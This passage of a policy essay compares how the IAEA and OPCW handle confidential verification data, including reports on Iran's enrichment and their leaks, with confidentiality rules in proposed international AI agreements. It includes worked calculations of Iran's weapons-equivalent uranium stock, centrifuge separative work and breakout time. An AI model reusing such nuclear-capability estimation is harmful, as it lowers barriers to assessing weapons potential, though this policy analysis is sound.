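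The wording for the nuclear-weapon states is deliberately loose. In the published Statement for 2019, the IAEA concluded that the material it had checked in these states either "remained in peaceful activities" or had left safeguards in a way that the agreements allowed. This sentence doesn't show whether any state withdrew material, but the Background states that there were no such withdrawals in France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. China is the only one of the five missing from that list. The obvious inference is that China withdrew some material, as its agreement allowed, although the secretariat never wrote this down. The leaked *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) lists the same four states and also omits China.

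A missing conclusion can be just as easy to misread. The IAEA drew conclusions for only 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. The other 15 had small quantities protocols based on an old text, which suspends most of the usual procedures, including the state's duty to give the IAEA a first inventory of its material. Five years earlier, 32 states had the old protocol, and the secretariat reached a conclusion for all of them. The 15 states may have changed nothing in the meantime, but the secretariat had become stricter about drawing conclusions.

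Readers can also work out from the 2024 totals that one state with an additional protocol got no conclusion, although the IAEA doesn't state this. Of the 190 states, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had additional protocols. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 and the lower one for 61, which leaves one state. Of the 45 states with only a comprehensive agreement, 31 got a conclusion and 14 did not, which accounts for the rest of the 15 states without one. The identity of the one state with a protocol but no conclusion has little commercial value, but the same subtraction would work on more valuable numbers.

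Figures for 2025 came out partly through speeches, since a delegate who wants to praise or criticise a restricted report usually has to mention what is in it. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board in June, put the number of broader conclusions at 75 again, with 63 evaluations still under way. The EU also said that the IAEA had again been unable to reach the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because of conditions outside Ukraine's control, and had reached no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

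### Finding the state that the summary left out

According to the summary at the front of the report for 2019, the secretariat had been "unable to draw" the broader conclusion for "one State" that had received it before, which is unusual. The summary doesn't name the state, but the Background lists every state with the broader conclusion, so anyone can compare the list for 2019 with the one for 2018.

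The leaked reports include the Background for both years. The 2018 list has 70 names and the 2019 list has 69. Libya is the only state on the 2018 list that is missing from the 2019 list, and the 2019 list has no new names. Davenport also identified Libya as the only state to drop off the list.

The list for the lower grade confirms the answer. It grew from 59 states to 62 with the addition of Benin, Ethiopia and Libya. Benin and Ethiopia had only just become eligible for that list, because their additional protocols took effect in September 2019. Libya's had been in force since 2006, so Libya had moved down a grade.

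In the terms used earlier for Run A, "one State" left 70 possibilities. If a reader thought them all equally likely, leaving out the name withheld log₂(70), or about 6.1, bits of information. The comparison recovers all of that information in about five minutes and requires no inside knowledge.

Readers needed the restricted part to learn why Libya lost the broader conclusion, which the comparison doesn't explain. Davenport quoted a passage in which the secretariat said it could not verify "the actual status of nuclear material previously declared by Libya" at a particular location. She thought poor security in the country had probably kept inspectors away. The governors could read Libya's name there, so the summary's vague wording can't have been meant to hide it from them and may simply have been polite.

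Davenport's article also suggests that the IAEA could no longer rule out signs of diversion in Libya, but the report was milder. It put Libya among the states where the secretariat had found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material, even though inspectors could not check all of it. Someone who read only the published list would have learned of the lower grade but not of this sizable qualification.

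The same summary omits another state's name, but readers can work it out. During 2019, the IAEA began "integrated safeguards", a lighter mix of inspections for states with the broader conclusion, in one more state. The total was 67 in both years, but a comparison of the names shows that Liechtenstein had joined and Libya had left.

These comparisons are examples of differencing, which means learning a withheld fact by comparing two reports or subtracting known figures from a total. It worked here because the IAEA published complete lists of names and sorted the states in the same way both years. It can't identify the three states that refused access to parts of their facilities, because there is no list of cooperative states to compare against. It would also have been less exact if two states had lost the broader conclusion for different reasons, because the lists would have shown both names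 but not which reason applied to which state.

An AI body would have fewer names to list, so if one of ten approved developers were missing the next year, readers would hardly need to compare the two lists to notice. The body could leave the names out of its public list, but council members would presumably still know which developers had come up for review.

### What the chemical weapons body sends to every member

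The IAEA's annual report is about states, so it rarely involves the secrets of individual companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to deal with company secrets more directly. It inspects private chemical plants, because some chemicals used in ordinary products can also be used in weapons. The owners of these plants have recipes, customers and production plans to protect.

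The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that created the OPCW, devotes an entire annex to confidentiality. Like paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, this Confidentiality Annex bans most publication, but it also lists what every member state must routinely receive so that it can be sure the others are complying:

- the declarations that other members submit, both when they join and each year
- general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification
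- any other information that the Convention requires the OPCW to give to all members

States have to declare the name, owner or operator, location and main activities of individual plants that make or use certain chemicals of concern. A government can therefore learn more about one foreign factory from routine OPCW data than from the IAEA's Safeguards Statement. If an AI agreement copied this list, every member would receive each home state's declarations about its developers, including members with rival developers.

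The Annex is stricter about what inspectors find inside a plant. Their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance with the Convention. Where necessary, the secretariat must convert the information into a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone except the inspected state. This rule would suit an AI body well, since a secretariat could turn test scores into a statement that the model was below a limit. But governors could argue over what is "relevant" just as they could over what is "necessary" under paragraph 5.

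The OPCW's confidentiality policy also sets three levels of secrecy, in rising order of the harm a leak could cause: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The leaked IAEA reports, by contrast, carry one general marking. The state that supplies information can designate it as confidential, and so can the OPCW's Director-General if disclosure could damage that state or the working of the Convention.

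The OPCW's annual Verification Implementation Report, its nearest equivalent to the IAEA's report, is classified as Highly Protected, the organisation's top confidentiality level. The OPCW publishes a much less detailed summary. Every member state can read the full report, and the classification determines how carefully each government must store and share it. Under the same rule at an AI body, a rival developer's home state would receive the most sensitive routine document along with every other member.

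The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to handle information they receive from the OPCW according to its level of confidentiality and to explain, if asked, how they do so. The IAEA's Statute has no such rule. An AI body would probably want one, though officials would still know what they had read.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. That could be too short for a chemical process that a company expects to use for decades, but it would probably be long enough for most facts about a training run, because rivals catch up quickly.

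When confidential information leaks, the Director-General investigates and can punish staff or waive their immunity from prosecution. The OPCW itself is not liable for breaches by its staff. If a breach involves both a member state and the organisation, the case can go to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. The Conference, in which every member state has a seat, appoints the commission's 20 members, four from each regional group.

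No dispute appears ever to have reached the commission, but this is weak evidence that the OPCW keeps secrets well, because a chemical company can't bring a case itself. The company would have to notice that a competitor had learned something, trace the leak to the OPCW rather than to a former employee or a hacker, and then persuade its government to start a dispute with an organisation to which that government belongs. The OPCW may still keep secrets well, as chemical companies have tolerated its inspections since 1997 without any famous leak.

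## The IAEA's reports to its Board on Iran

Many of the IAEA's well-known leaks concern Iran. Before each quarterly Board meeting, the secretariat writes at least one separate report on Iran, with far more detail than the annual report gives on most states. These reports show how much a council wants to know once it suspects a state of hiding something, and how soon the information reaches outsiders.

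*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) was one of the IAEA's last reports on Iran before the war of June 2025. Director General Rafael Grossi sent the 13-page report to the Board and the UN Security Council on 31 May. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites 13 days later, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

The report is mostly about enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6). Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons use about 90%. Iran connects its centrifuges in groups called cascades. It has several centrifuge models, including the IR-1, which is the oldest, and the much more productive IR-6.

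The IAEA secretariat estimated that Iran had 9,247.6 kg of enriched uranium on 17 May 2025. The part stored as gas included 5,508.8 kg enriched to up to 5%, 274.5 kg to up to 20%, and 408.6 kg to up to 60%. The secretariat printed the change since the previous report beside each figure. The stock of 60% uranium had grown by 133.8 kg in about three months.

The figures for centrifuges were just as exact. At Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, up to 350 IR-6 machines were enriching uranium to 60% on 28 May, and up to 870 more were enriching it to 5%. The main plant at Natanz had 82 cascades running. At the pilot plant next door, inspectors counted the machines under test, including one IR-7, one IR-8, one IR-8B and one IR-9. The AI equivalent would be a list of every experimental model in a developer's laboratory.

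The secretariat also disclosed that in December 2024 Iran had started to feed the 60% cascades at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%, which raised their output to more than 34 kg a month. Any enrichment engineer could have predicted the increase, so the report revealed a decision more than a technique. A similar sentence about a training run could help a rival developer a great deal, because nobody can predict as reliably which change to a training method will work.

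Governors could also read about Iran's plans, including a single cascade of up to 1,152 IR-6 centrifuges that Iran had not yet installed. They could see gaps in inspection from a table that gave the date of the last check on each subject, which was 28 May 2025 for Fordow but February 2021 for centrifuge manufacturing.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), another quarterly report, dated 26 February, dealt mainly with old suspicions. The secretariat named four places that Iran had never declared and described what it thought had happened there. At Lavisan-Shian, for example, it concluded that someone had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal to make flakes, then treated the flakes chemically.

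The February report also quoted Iran's letters and gave their dates. The secretariat had found that some uranium from experiments in the 1990s was unaccounted for, and on 2 October 2024 Iran called this result "not correct". The Agency defended its results on 21 October, and Iran rejected them again on 6 November. Governors could follow the whole argument, but the secretariat withheld the amount of missing uranium. It reported only that the amount was larger than it had first told Iran.

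### From kilograms to weapons

Outsiders can turn the stock figures into a rough measure of Iran's capability with a single division. The IAEA's yardstick is the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which the Agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA later estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to at most 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, so the calculation is

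440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6.

The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. According to Boston 25 News' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, Grossi gave the Associated Press the same number and said it didn't mean Iran had a weapon. By this measure, Iran added about three weapons' worth of material between February and May 2025.

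The division assumes that all the uranium-235 would end up in weapons. In practice, some would stay in the tails, the depleted stream that centrifuges produce alongside the enriched one. If the tails contained 20% uranium-235, the stock would be enough for nine weapons.

How quickly Iran could finish the enrichment depends on the centrifuges. The secretariat reported how many were running but not how good they were. Readers could work that out from the material going in and coming out. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, using the function

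V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)),

where *x* is the share of uranium-235. To find the work done, they multiply the weight of the product by its V, add the same for the tails, and subtract the same for the feed.

Between 8 February and 16 May 2025, the IR-6 machines that made 60% uranium at Fordow took in 560.3 kg of UF6 enriched to about 20%. They produced 166.6 kg at about 60% and 396.9 kg of tails at no more than 5%. Uranium makes up about 68% of the weight of UF6, so these amounts contain 379, 113 and 268 kg of uranium. The work done was therefore

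(113 × 0.081) + (268 × 2.650) − (379 × 0.832) ≈ 404 units.

For 350 centrifuges over 97 days, that is a little over 4 units per machine per year. But the enrichment levels in the report are upper limits, and the amounts of uranium-235 going in and coming out match only if the tails were closer to 3%. Correcting for this raises the figure to about 6.

An inspector's accounts of nuclear material at an enrichment plant reveal how well the centrifuges perform, even if no report states the figure. Such accounts reveal little about how a reactor works. An AI secretariat could similarly disclose a developer's efficiency if it reported how much compute a training run used and how much the model improved.

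If each centrifuge did 5 separative work units a year, the 1,220 IR-6s running at Fordow could have turned 60% uranium into enough 90% uranium for one weapon in about four days. This estimate excludes the time Iran would need to reconnect the cascades and build a weapon.

The figures also remained useful after the inspectors had left. The May report showed that Iran had made 125.4 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in 97 days. Another 27 days of production at that rate would have brought the stockpile to 443.5 kg on 13 June. That is within 1% of the IAEA's own estimate of 440.9 kg, of which it had verified 432.9 kg.

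### Detail follows the Board's questions

The reports were not always this detailed. Opponents of the Iranian government revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the Board asked for a full account of Iran's nuclear work. By November 2003, the secretariat was reporting many hidden activities, including experiments that separated plutonium. In November 2011, it added a long annex on possible weapons research, based partly on information from more than ten member states. Some governors were therefore reading the secretariat's account of intelligence from their own governments.

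The reports became shorter under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. In early 2016, the secretariat told the Board that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium had stayed within the deal's limit of 300 kg, but did not say how much Iran had.

Critics in Washington complained that the new reports were too thin for outsiders to check. Yukiya Amano, Grossi's predecessor, defended them by saying that the earlier resolutions on Iran had ended, so his reports had a different legal basis. By February 2017, after about a year of reporting only that Iran was within the limit, the secretariat was giving a figure for Iran's stock of enriched uranium, 101.7 kg. It did so even though Iran was well below the limit and nobody was accusing it of breaking that rule.

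Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and stopped applying its nuclear commitments altogether in February 2021. The secretariat then had more to report about Iran's uranium, but it had lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges and could report less about them.

Until November 2025, the Board left the level of detail to the secretariat. That month, it ordered a report before every quarterly meeting on the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium and on its centrifuge inventories. Iran's safeguards agreement has the same paragraph 5 as the IAEA template, which does not say who decides what the Board needs to know. In practice, a majority of governors can vote for a list of what the secretariat must report. An AI body's council would probably do the same for a developer under suspicion.

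### Reporting what the Agency cannot verify

When the order came, the secretariat was poorly placed to carry it out. By the end of June 2025, the Agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, the secretariat repeated the Board's list of questions and explained that it could answer hardly any of them.

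| Subject | Report of 31 May 2025 | Report of 4 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All enriched uranium | 9,247.6 kg on 17 May 2025 | 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025, nothing later |
| Uranium at up to 60% | 408.6 kg on 17 May 2025 | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, nothing later |
| Centrifuges | Models, numbers and halls | No current information |
| Inspectors' access | Many checks in May 2025, some gaps since 2021 | During the reporting period, only the Bushehr power station |
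| Satellite images | One footnote | Damage at several sites, and vehicles near a storage tunnel |

The secretariat wrote that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. It could inspect only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and was never the main worry.

The June 2026 report still contained sensitive facts. The secretariat listed 22 declared facilities and sorted most of them by whether the 2025 attacks had affected them. It also described regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The vehicles were visible in commercially available satellite images, but a buyer would not necessarily have known what was in the tunnels. Grossi, however, had already said publicly in March that he believed much of the 60% uranium was there.

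Inspectors still had no access in September, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, the Board had already found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. It had also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline, and the Board waited 15 months. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four governments that proposed the September resolution called the referral a "mandatory action" and praised the Board's patience in postponing it. Their main evidence came from Grossi's latest report, dated 1 September. They quoted it in a speech that the UK government published,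 so readers could learn some of the report's contents without a leak.

The resolution passed on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. All the governors had the same report, so missing facts don't explain the split. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Both can veto action by the Security Council, which makes new penalties unlikely. The Council did impose sanctions after the Board's 2006 referral.

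By the next report, on 13 November 2026, inspectors had visited Bushehr once more. The secretariat was now "increasingly concerned" about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2026). Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. More than a year later, the Agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

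Letters partly made up for the missing inspection data. The secretariat quoted one to the Board in which Iran said it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening new attacks. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi suggested "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. If a home state kept reviewers away from a developer, an AI council would probably receive the same mixture of old figures, satellite images and correspondence.

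The secretariat wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, which is different from concluding that it had. Readers can easily mistake a report like this for an accusation. The Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) made this distinction in its introduction to the report.

Journalists were still using the figure of 440.9 kg in November 2026, 17 months after the date it refers to. Uranium changes very little in that time, so the figure is still a useful guide to what Iran might have, although nobody outside Iran knows how much survived the attacks. A developer's test scores from 17 months earlier would probably describe a model that few people still used. A leaked AI report would therefore lose its value much faster than a leaked report on Iran.

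### Iran's complaint

Iran objected to the reports long before the war. In February 2021, its ambassador sent the IAEA a long note on confidentiality, which the IAEA circulated at Iran's request as INFCIRC/954. The ambassador complained about how much detail the reports contained, how many people could read them, how early the press got them, and how the Board published them.

He objected to the level of detail in the reports and cited the technical arrangements attached to Iran's safeguards agreement. These let the Agency publish a list of facilities and the amounts and types of nuclear material in "effective kilograms", but the reports gave some quantities in grams and described how Iran was building and running its plants. He considered this unnecessary and incompatible with the Agency's duty of confidentiality, and he had the same objection to the secretariat's technical briefings for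 diplomats.

An effective kilogram is a unit that gives more weight to uranium that is closer to weapons grade. For enriched uranium, the Agency multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment. In May 2025, Iran had 274.5 kg of gas at 20% and 408.6 kg at 60%, which comes to

(274.5 × 0.20²) + (408.6 × 0.60²) ≈ 158 effective kilograms.

If the secretariat had reported only this total for highly enriched uranium, governors could not have told whether Iran had 439 kg at 60% or almost four tonnes at 20%. The difference mattered urgently to the Board because Iran would need much more work to turn the second stock into weapons-grade uranium.

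The complaint about grams also turned out to be weaker than it sounds. Within days of the ambassador's note, the IAEA reported that Iran had made 3.6 grams of uranium metal, which a report in whole kilograms would have rounded to zero. That is too little for a weapon, but the 2015 deal banned Iran from making any uranium metal for 15 years because a weapon's core can be made of it.

Iran had a better case against how widely the reports were distributed. The secretariat posts them on GovAtom, a website for member states. Iran's ambassador said more than 1,000 people had access, including some who had left their countries' diplomatic missions but still had active accounts. He argued that paragraph 5 lets the Agency inform the Board, not the whole membership, and asked the Agency to send the reports only to Board members.

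That would sharply cut the number of readers while still giving governors all the information. It would do little about the readers Iran most fears, because the United States, Britain and France are regular members of the Board. Member states outside the Board might also object that they could be elected to it later and would then need to know the history of the case.

The ambassador wanted the secretariat to mark every report on Iran "confidential" instead of "restricted". He also asked for an investigation of complaints against Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, and for a commission on confidentiality modelled on the chemical weapons body's.

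Iran's legal argument was strongest on publication. Paragraph 5 allows only summaries to be published, and only with the consent of the states concerned. Iran argued that the Board therefore could not publish the Director General's reports without Iran's consent, and that the reports were too detailed to count as summaries. The IAEA's short cover note to INFCIRC/954 contained no reply to any of these points.

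The best answer to Iran's complaint about detail is that the Board needs detail to make its decisions. Paragraph 5 lets specific information go to the Board "to the extent necessary", and a government that votes to find a state in breach needs to know what the state did. The Board's finding of June 2025 rested on failures that the secretariat had "detailed" in a report two weeks earlier. If the secretariat had reported only its conclusion, Iran could fairly have objected that governors were condemning it on the secretariat's word alone.

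Governors on the IAEA's Board can read a report without the public seeing it. Article XII.C of the Statute requires the Board to report a breach to all IAEA members and the UN, but doesn't require it to inform the public.

### Same-day leaks and release by vote

The press often gets the reports before the Board meets. Reuters and the Associated Press both saw the confidential report of 13 November 2026 on the day the secretariat circulated it. Tabnak printed a Persian text that it described as complete and said it had received exclusively. Grossi didn't address the Board until 18 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

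The same thing had happened in June, when All Israel News relayed an Associated Press story about the report of 4 June 2026 while it was still confidential. On 31 May 2025, the IAEA sent the Board a long report on Iran's undeclared sites. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) came out on 6 June, three days before Grossi presented the report to the governors. Delegates could therefore read an outside analysis of a confidential report before the meeting.

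Nobody has shown publicly who leaks the reports, and so many people read them that it would be hard to find out. Iran's earlier complaints were about Western media, but an Iranian outlet, Tabnak, published the most complete version in November 2026, without naming its source. Someone on the Iranian side may have thought the full text would do Iran less harm than other people's summaries.

The Board usually votes within days to remove the restriction (the IAEA calls this derestriction), which makes the leaks obsolete. The secretariat then stamps the date on the cover.

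| Date of report | Date of release by the Board | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 7 |
| 31 May 2025 (on enrichment) | 11 June 2025 | 11 |
| 4 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 6 |

Under the 1996 policy, Board documents normally become public after two years. The stamps record the Board's decision but no consent from Iran. A state or developer that accepted an AI agreement with similar rules should therefore assume that a majority could publish a report about it within two weeks.

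Once a report has leaked, the case for releasing it is fairly strong. The public can check press stories against the text, and governments can quote it in speeches without worrying about breaking a rule. But releasing leaked reports also encourages leaks, because a government that wants a report published only has to get it to a journalist first.

### Leaks, targets and stolen papers

Iran's most serious accusation is that the United States has access to inspectors' information and could use it to find new targets. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026), by the Iranian news agency ABNA, set out this position. The leaks to journalists are well documented, but ABNA offered no evidence that inspectors had passed anything secret to American military planners.

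The timing explains some of Iran's suspicion. On 11 June 2025, the Board published a report that identified which part of Fordow was producing uranium enriched to 60%, and the bombing began two days later. But military planners must have started much earlier, and Fordow, Natanz and the main site at Isfahan had been publicly known for years. Iran says the attacks also hit the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had never visited and still cannot locate. If so, the attackers either had a source other than the IAEA or hit the plant by chance.

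The argument resumed in November 2026, when the US military advertised a reward for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel. It offered up to $20 million and possible relocation, according to The Straits Times' *Iran slams US’ ‘repugnant’ $25 million reward for nuclear info* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi and the UN on 10 November. According to Tehran Times' *Araghchi urges UN, IAEA to condemn US reward offer*, he asked Grossi to reaffirm the confidentiality of safeguards and prevent anyone from misusing information that inspectors had collected. The secretariat mentioned Iran's concern in its confidential report three days later, and the Associated Press soon reported that as well.

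The reward is some evidence against Iran's theory, since a government that could read everything the inspectors knew would have less reason to pay for information. It is weak evidence because the inspectors had seen so little since June 2025 that even full access to their files would have left large gaps. The offer also shows a risk that confidentiality rules can't remove, as $20 million could tempt an inspector as easily as an Iranian engineer.

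In June 2025, Grossi in turn accused Iranian authorities of having held confidential Agency documents. Press reports in 2022 had described such documents among papers that Israel took from an Iranian archive, and suggested that Iranian officials had used them to prepare answers to inspectors. The secretariat's files can therefore be as useful to the state under inspection as to its enemies, because they show which questions inspectors are likely to ask next.

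## Who would see the findings under proposed AI agreements

IAEA inspectors counted the centrifuges at Fordow, and other governments learned what the inspectors had seen mainly from the secretariat's reports. Some proposed AI agreements would give rival governments no more direct access to a developer than that. Another would let a rival government send its own inspectors into the developer's data centre.

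### Two rivals who see everything

That proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The draft would ban Run A because its compute is about 300 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The review process covers runs between 10²² FLOP and that limit.

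The council would start with two members, the United States and China. Each could veto any decision of the secretariat, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body. Before a training run started, the home state would have to give the secretariat all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The secretariat's staff would read the code and data under supervision, either at the training site or through a secure system. Inspectors representing the United States and China would also have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. Once training began, the secretariat could ask for copies of the partly trained model and, at the end, the finished one.

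Under Article X of the draft, the secretariat passes everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. It "does not filter or withhold information" from either government. If these rules applied to Run A, the rival's government would receive the secretariat's whole report, and the code would accompany the line on methods.

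Other clauses in the draft are much more protective. Article X also requires the secretariat to guard commercial and industrial secrets, in words close to paragraph 5 of the IAEA template. After a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site), inspectors may give the council "only what information is pertinent to the Agreement". But the council consists of the United States and China, the same two governments entitled to the unfiltered inspection results.

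Inspectors could reconcile these clauses by leaving irrelevant secrets out of their reports to the secretariat, which would then have nothing to withhold. That might work for challenge inspections, but it can't work for an ordinary training run, because the home state has to submit all the code and data at the start. The duty to guard secrets would then protect the developer from thieves, journalists and most other member states, but not from the rival it probably fears most.

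The draft also forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices off-site. This would make it hard to steal a training set of trillions of words, but an inspector can remember a training method that takes one sentence to explain. Article XIII sets the clearest limit, barring states from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft has no similar rule for code.

Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect the United States and China to insist on doing their own analysis to check each other. Neither would rely on an international staff's findings for its security, and two separate checks are also harder to fool than one. The draft cites START I, a nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 1994, as a precedent. Under the treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. This shows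 that rivals can agree to share sensitive technical information, but flight data show how a missile performs, so they are closer to a model's test scores than to its training code.

A stolen method would also be less useful under this agreement than it is today. No member could legally use it in a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or in a run above 10²² FLOP unless the secretariat had approved the technique. But a state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, and it would keep everything it had learned from years of its rival's training runs. It must then give up its large clusters of chips, though a government determined to leave might refuse.

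### How a list of permitted techniques reveals methods

The secretariat in the MIRI draft would keep a list of approved techniques, and any run above 10²² FLOP could use only those. The draft defines techniques broadly to include a model's architecture, the procedures that adjust its parameters, ways of choosing or generating training data, and ways of dividing the work among chips.

Suppose a developer has an unpublished procedure that halves the compute needed to train a model. To use it in a monitored run, the developer must ask the secretariat to add it to the list. Either council member can veto the addition, so American and Chinese officials would need to know enough about the procedure to decide.

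If the procedure is allowed, other developers would learn from its new entry on the list that it exists and that somebody thought it worth applying for. The draft doesn't specify who may read the list, but developers in every member state would need to know what is on it to comply. They could then start using the procedure themselves. A developer that expected this might decide not to apply, or not to do the research at all.

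A refusal could reveal even more. The draft restricts research that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute they need. If the secretariat refuses a technique for that reason, it in effect confirms that the technique works. The two governments on the council would know what the technique was, and either could tell its own developers to keep it in mind in case the agreement collapsed.

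OpenAI's use of recurrent depth became public through a press report. With a list like this, OpenAI would have had to describe the technique to Chinese officials before using it in any monitored run. The secretariat could disclose less by writing entries that cover whole families of techniques, but these entries would also permit some of the new methods the list is supposed to exclude.

The draft has a similar problem with accidental discoveries. Each state must set up a secure system for reporting discoveries that fall under the research restrictions, and the reports go to a division of the secretariat where every member state has a representative. A researcher who accidentally discovered a much cheaper way to train powerful models would therefore have to report it to an office with representatives from every rival member state.

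Scher and colleagues suggest that this division could borrow the practices of intelligence agencies, including the rule that whoever supplied a secret decides who else may see it. This would help a good deal, since most of the representatives would never see the discovery. But that rule is hard to combine with the requirement that the secretariat withhold nothing from the United States and China.

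### A summary, unless the head of the body decides otherwise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI, published a draft treaty to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article XIII, the secretariat may tell officials from member states which tests it is carrying out on models that developers have trained within the treaty's limits, and may give them a summary of the results. As in the MIRI draft, states get no access to a model without its owner's permission.

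A summary is far better for a developer than the full sharing in Article X of the MIRI draft. The article that provides for summaries also uses the word "may", so no state has a right to one. But it doesn't define a summary, which could be a single word or ten pages of scores. The names of the tests can also reveal information. If the secretariat gave one developer's model an extra test for biological weapons, officials would wonder what it had found in the first round.

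A summary is more workable because the secretariat would use the tests to decide whether the treaty's limits on compute, chips and research need to change. Scher and colleagues, whose draft contains almost the same article, write that the tests would show how capable a model can become with a given amount of compute. Member states might be able to judge a proposed limit without knowing which developer's model had led to it.

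The new limit could still reveal the result. Suppose the secretariat tests one developer's new model and, a month later, lowers the limit on training runs from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Every developer would have to be told the new limit, and the tested developer's rivals would reasonably infer that someone had built a surprisingly good model within the old one. If they knew whose model the secretariat had just tested, they could guess who had built it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. A cut of that size might look routine while research continued normally, but it would stand out under a ban on that research.

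The article also lets the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, go beyond the summary and give detailed information to member states or the public if this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI". Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and on that view it would be absurd for an official to keep quiet about a dangerous model to protect a trade secret. Even someone who thinks extinction is unlikely might want the official to be able to warn people.

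Scher and colleagues acknowledge that public disclosure is in tension with the confidentiality duties elsewhere in their draft. They point out that the IAEA has a similar secrecy rule and still publishes regular, detailed reports. That might not reassure a developer, since Iran's main complaint is that the rule did so little to limit the detail in those reports.

The override has a low threshold and puts a lot of trust in one person. "May be necessary" could cover almost any worrying test result, and the article doesn't require a vote, the home state's consent, or advance warning to the developer. In the MIRI version, the United States and China appoint and can recall the Director-General, which should discourage reckless disclosures. It could just as easily discourage necessary ones, since a council member whose own developer had built the dangerous model could try to veto the warning.

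### Certifying states instead of developers

A third approach avoids most of these problems by keeping developers' information within their home states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or training runs. It would check whether a state had put agreed standards into law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would license and inspect the developers. A rival's government would learn whether the home state had a certificate, but would receive none of the information in the report on Run A.

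The proposal borrows from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states supervise aviation and publishes each state's level of compliance. The United States can then ban airlines from a country whose government falls short. In the AI version, members would refuse to import products that depend on AI from an uncertified state, and could also refuse to sell it specialised chips. A state might have to adopt these bans to keep its own certificate, which would make enforcement automatic unless governments agreed to stop it.

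Trager and colleagues expect states with leading developers to accept this arrangement more easily than an agency modelled on the IAEA, because the developers would deal only with their own regulators. The regulators could also respond faster when a developer broke the rules. Trager and colleagues also warn that less advanced states may try to use an international body to learn technological secrets, as some are believed to have done at the IAEA. Two of the co-authors worked at Microsoft, which has an interest in keeping such secrets, although the proposal doesn't necessarily represent their employers' views.

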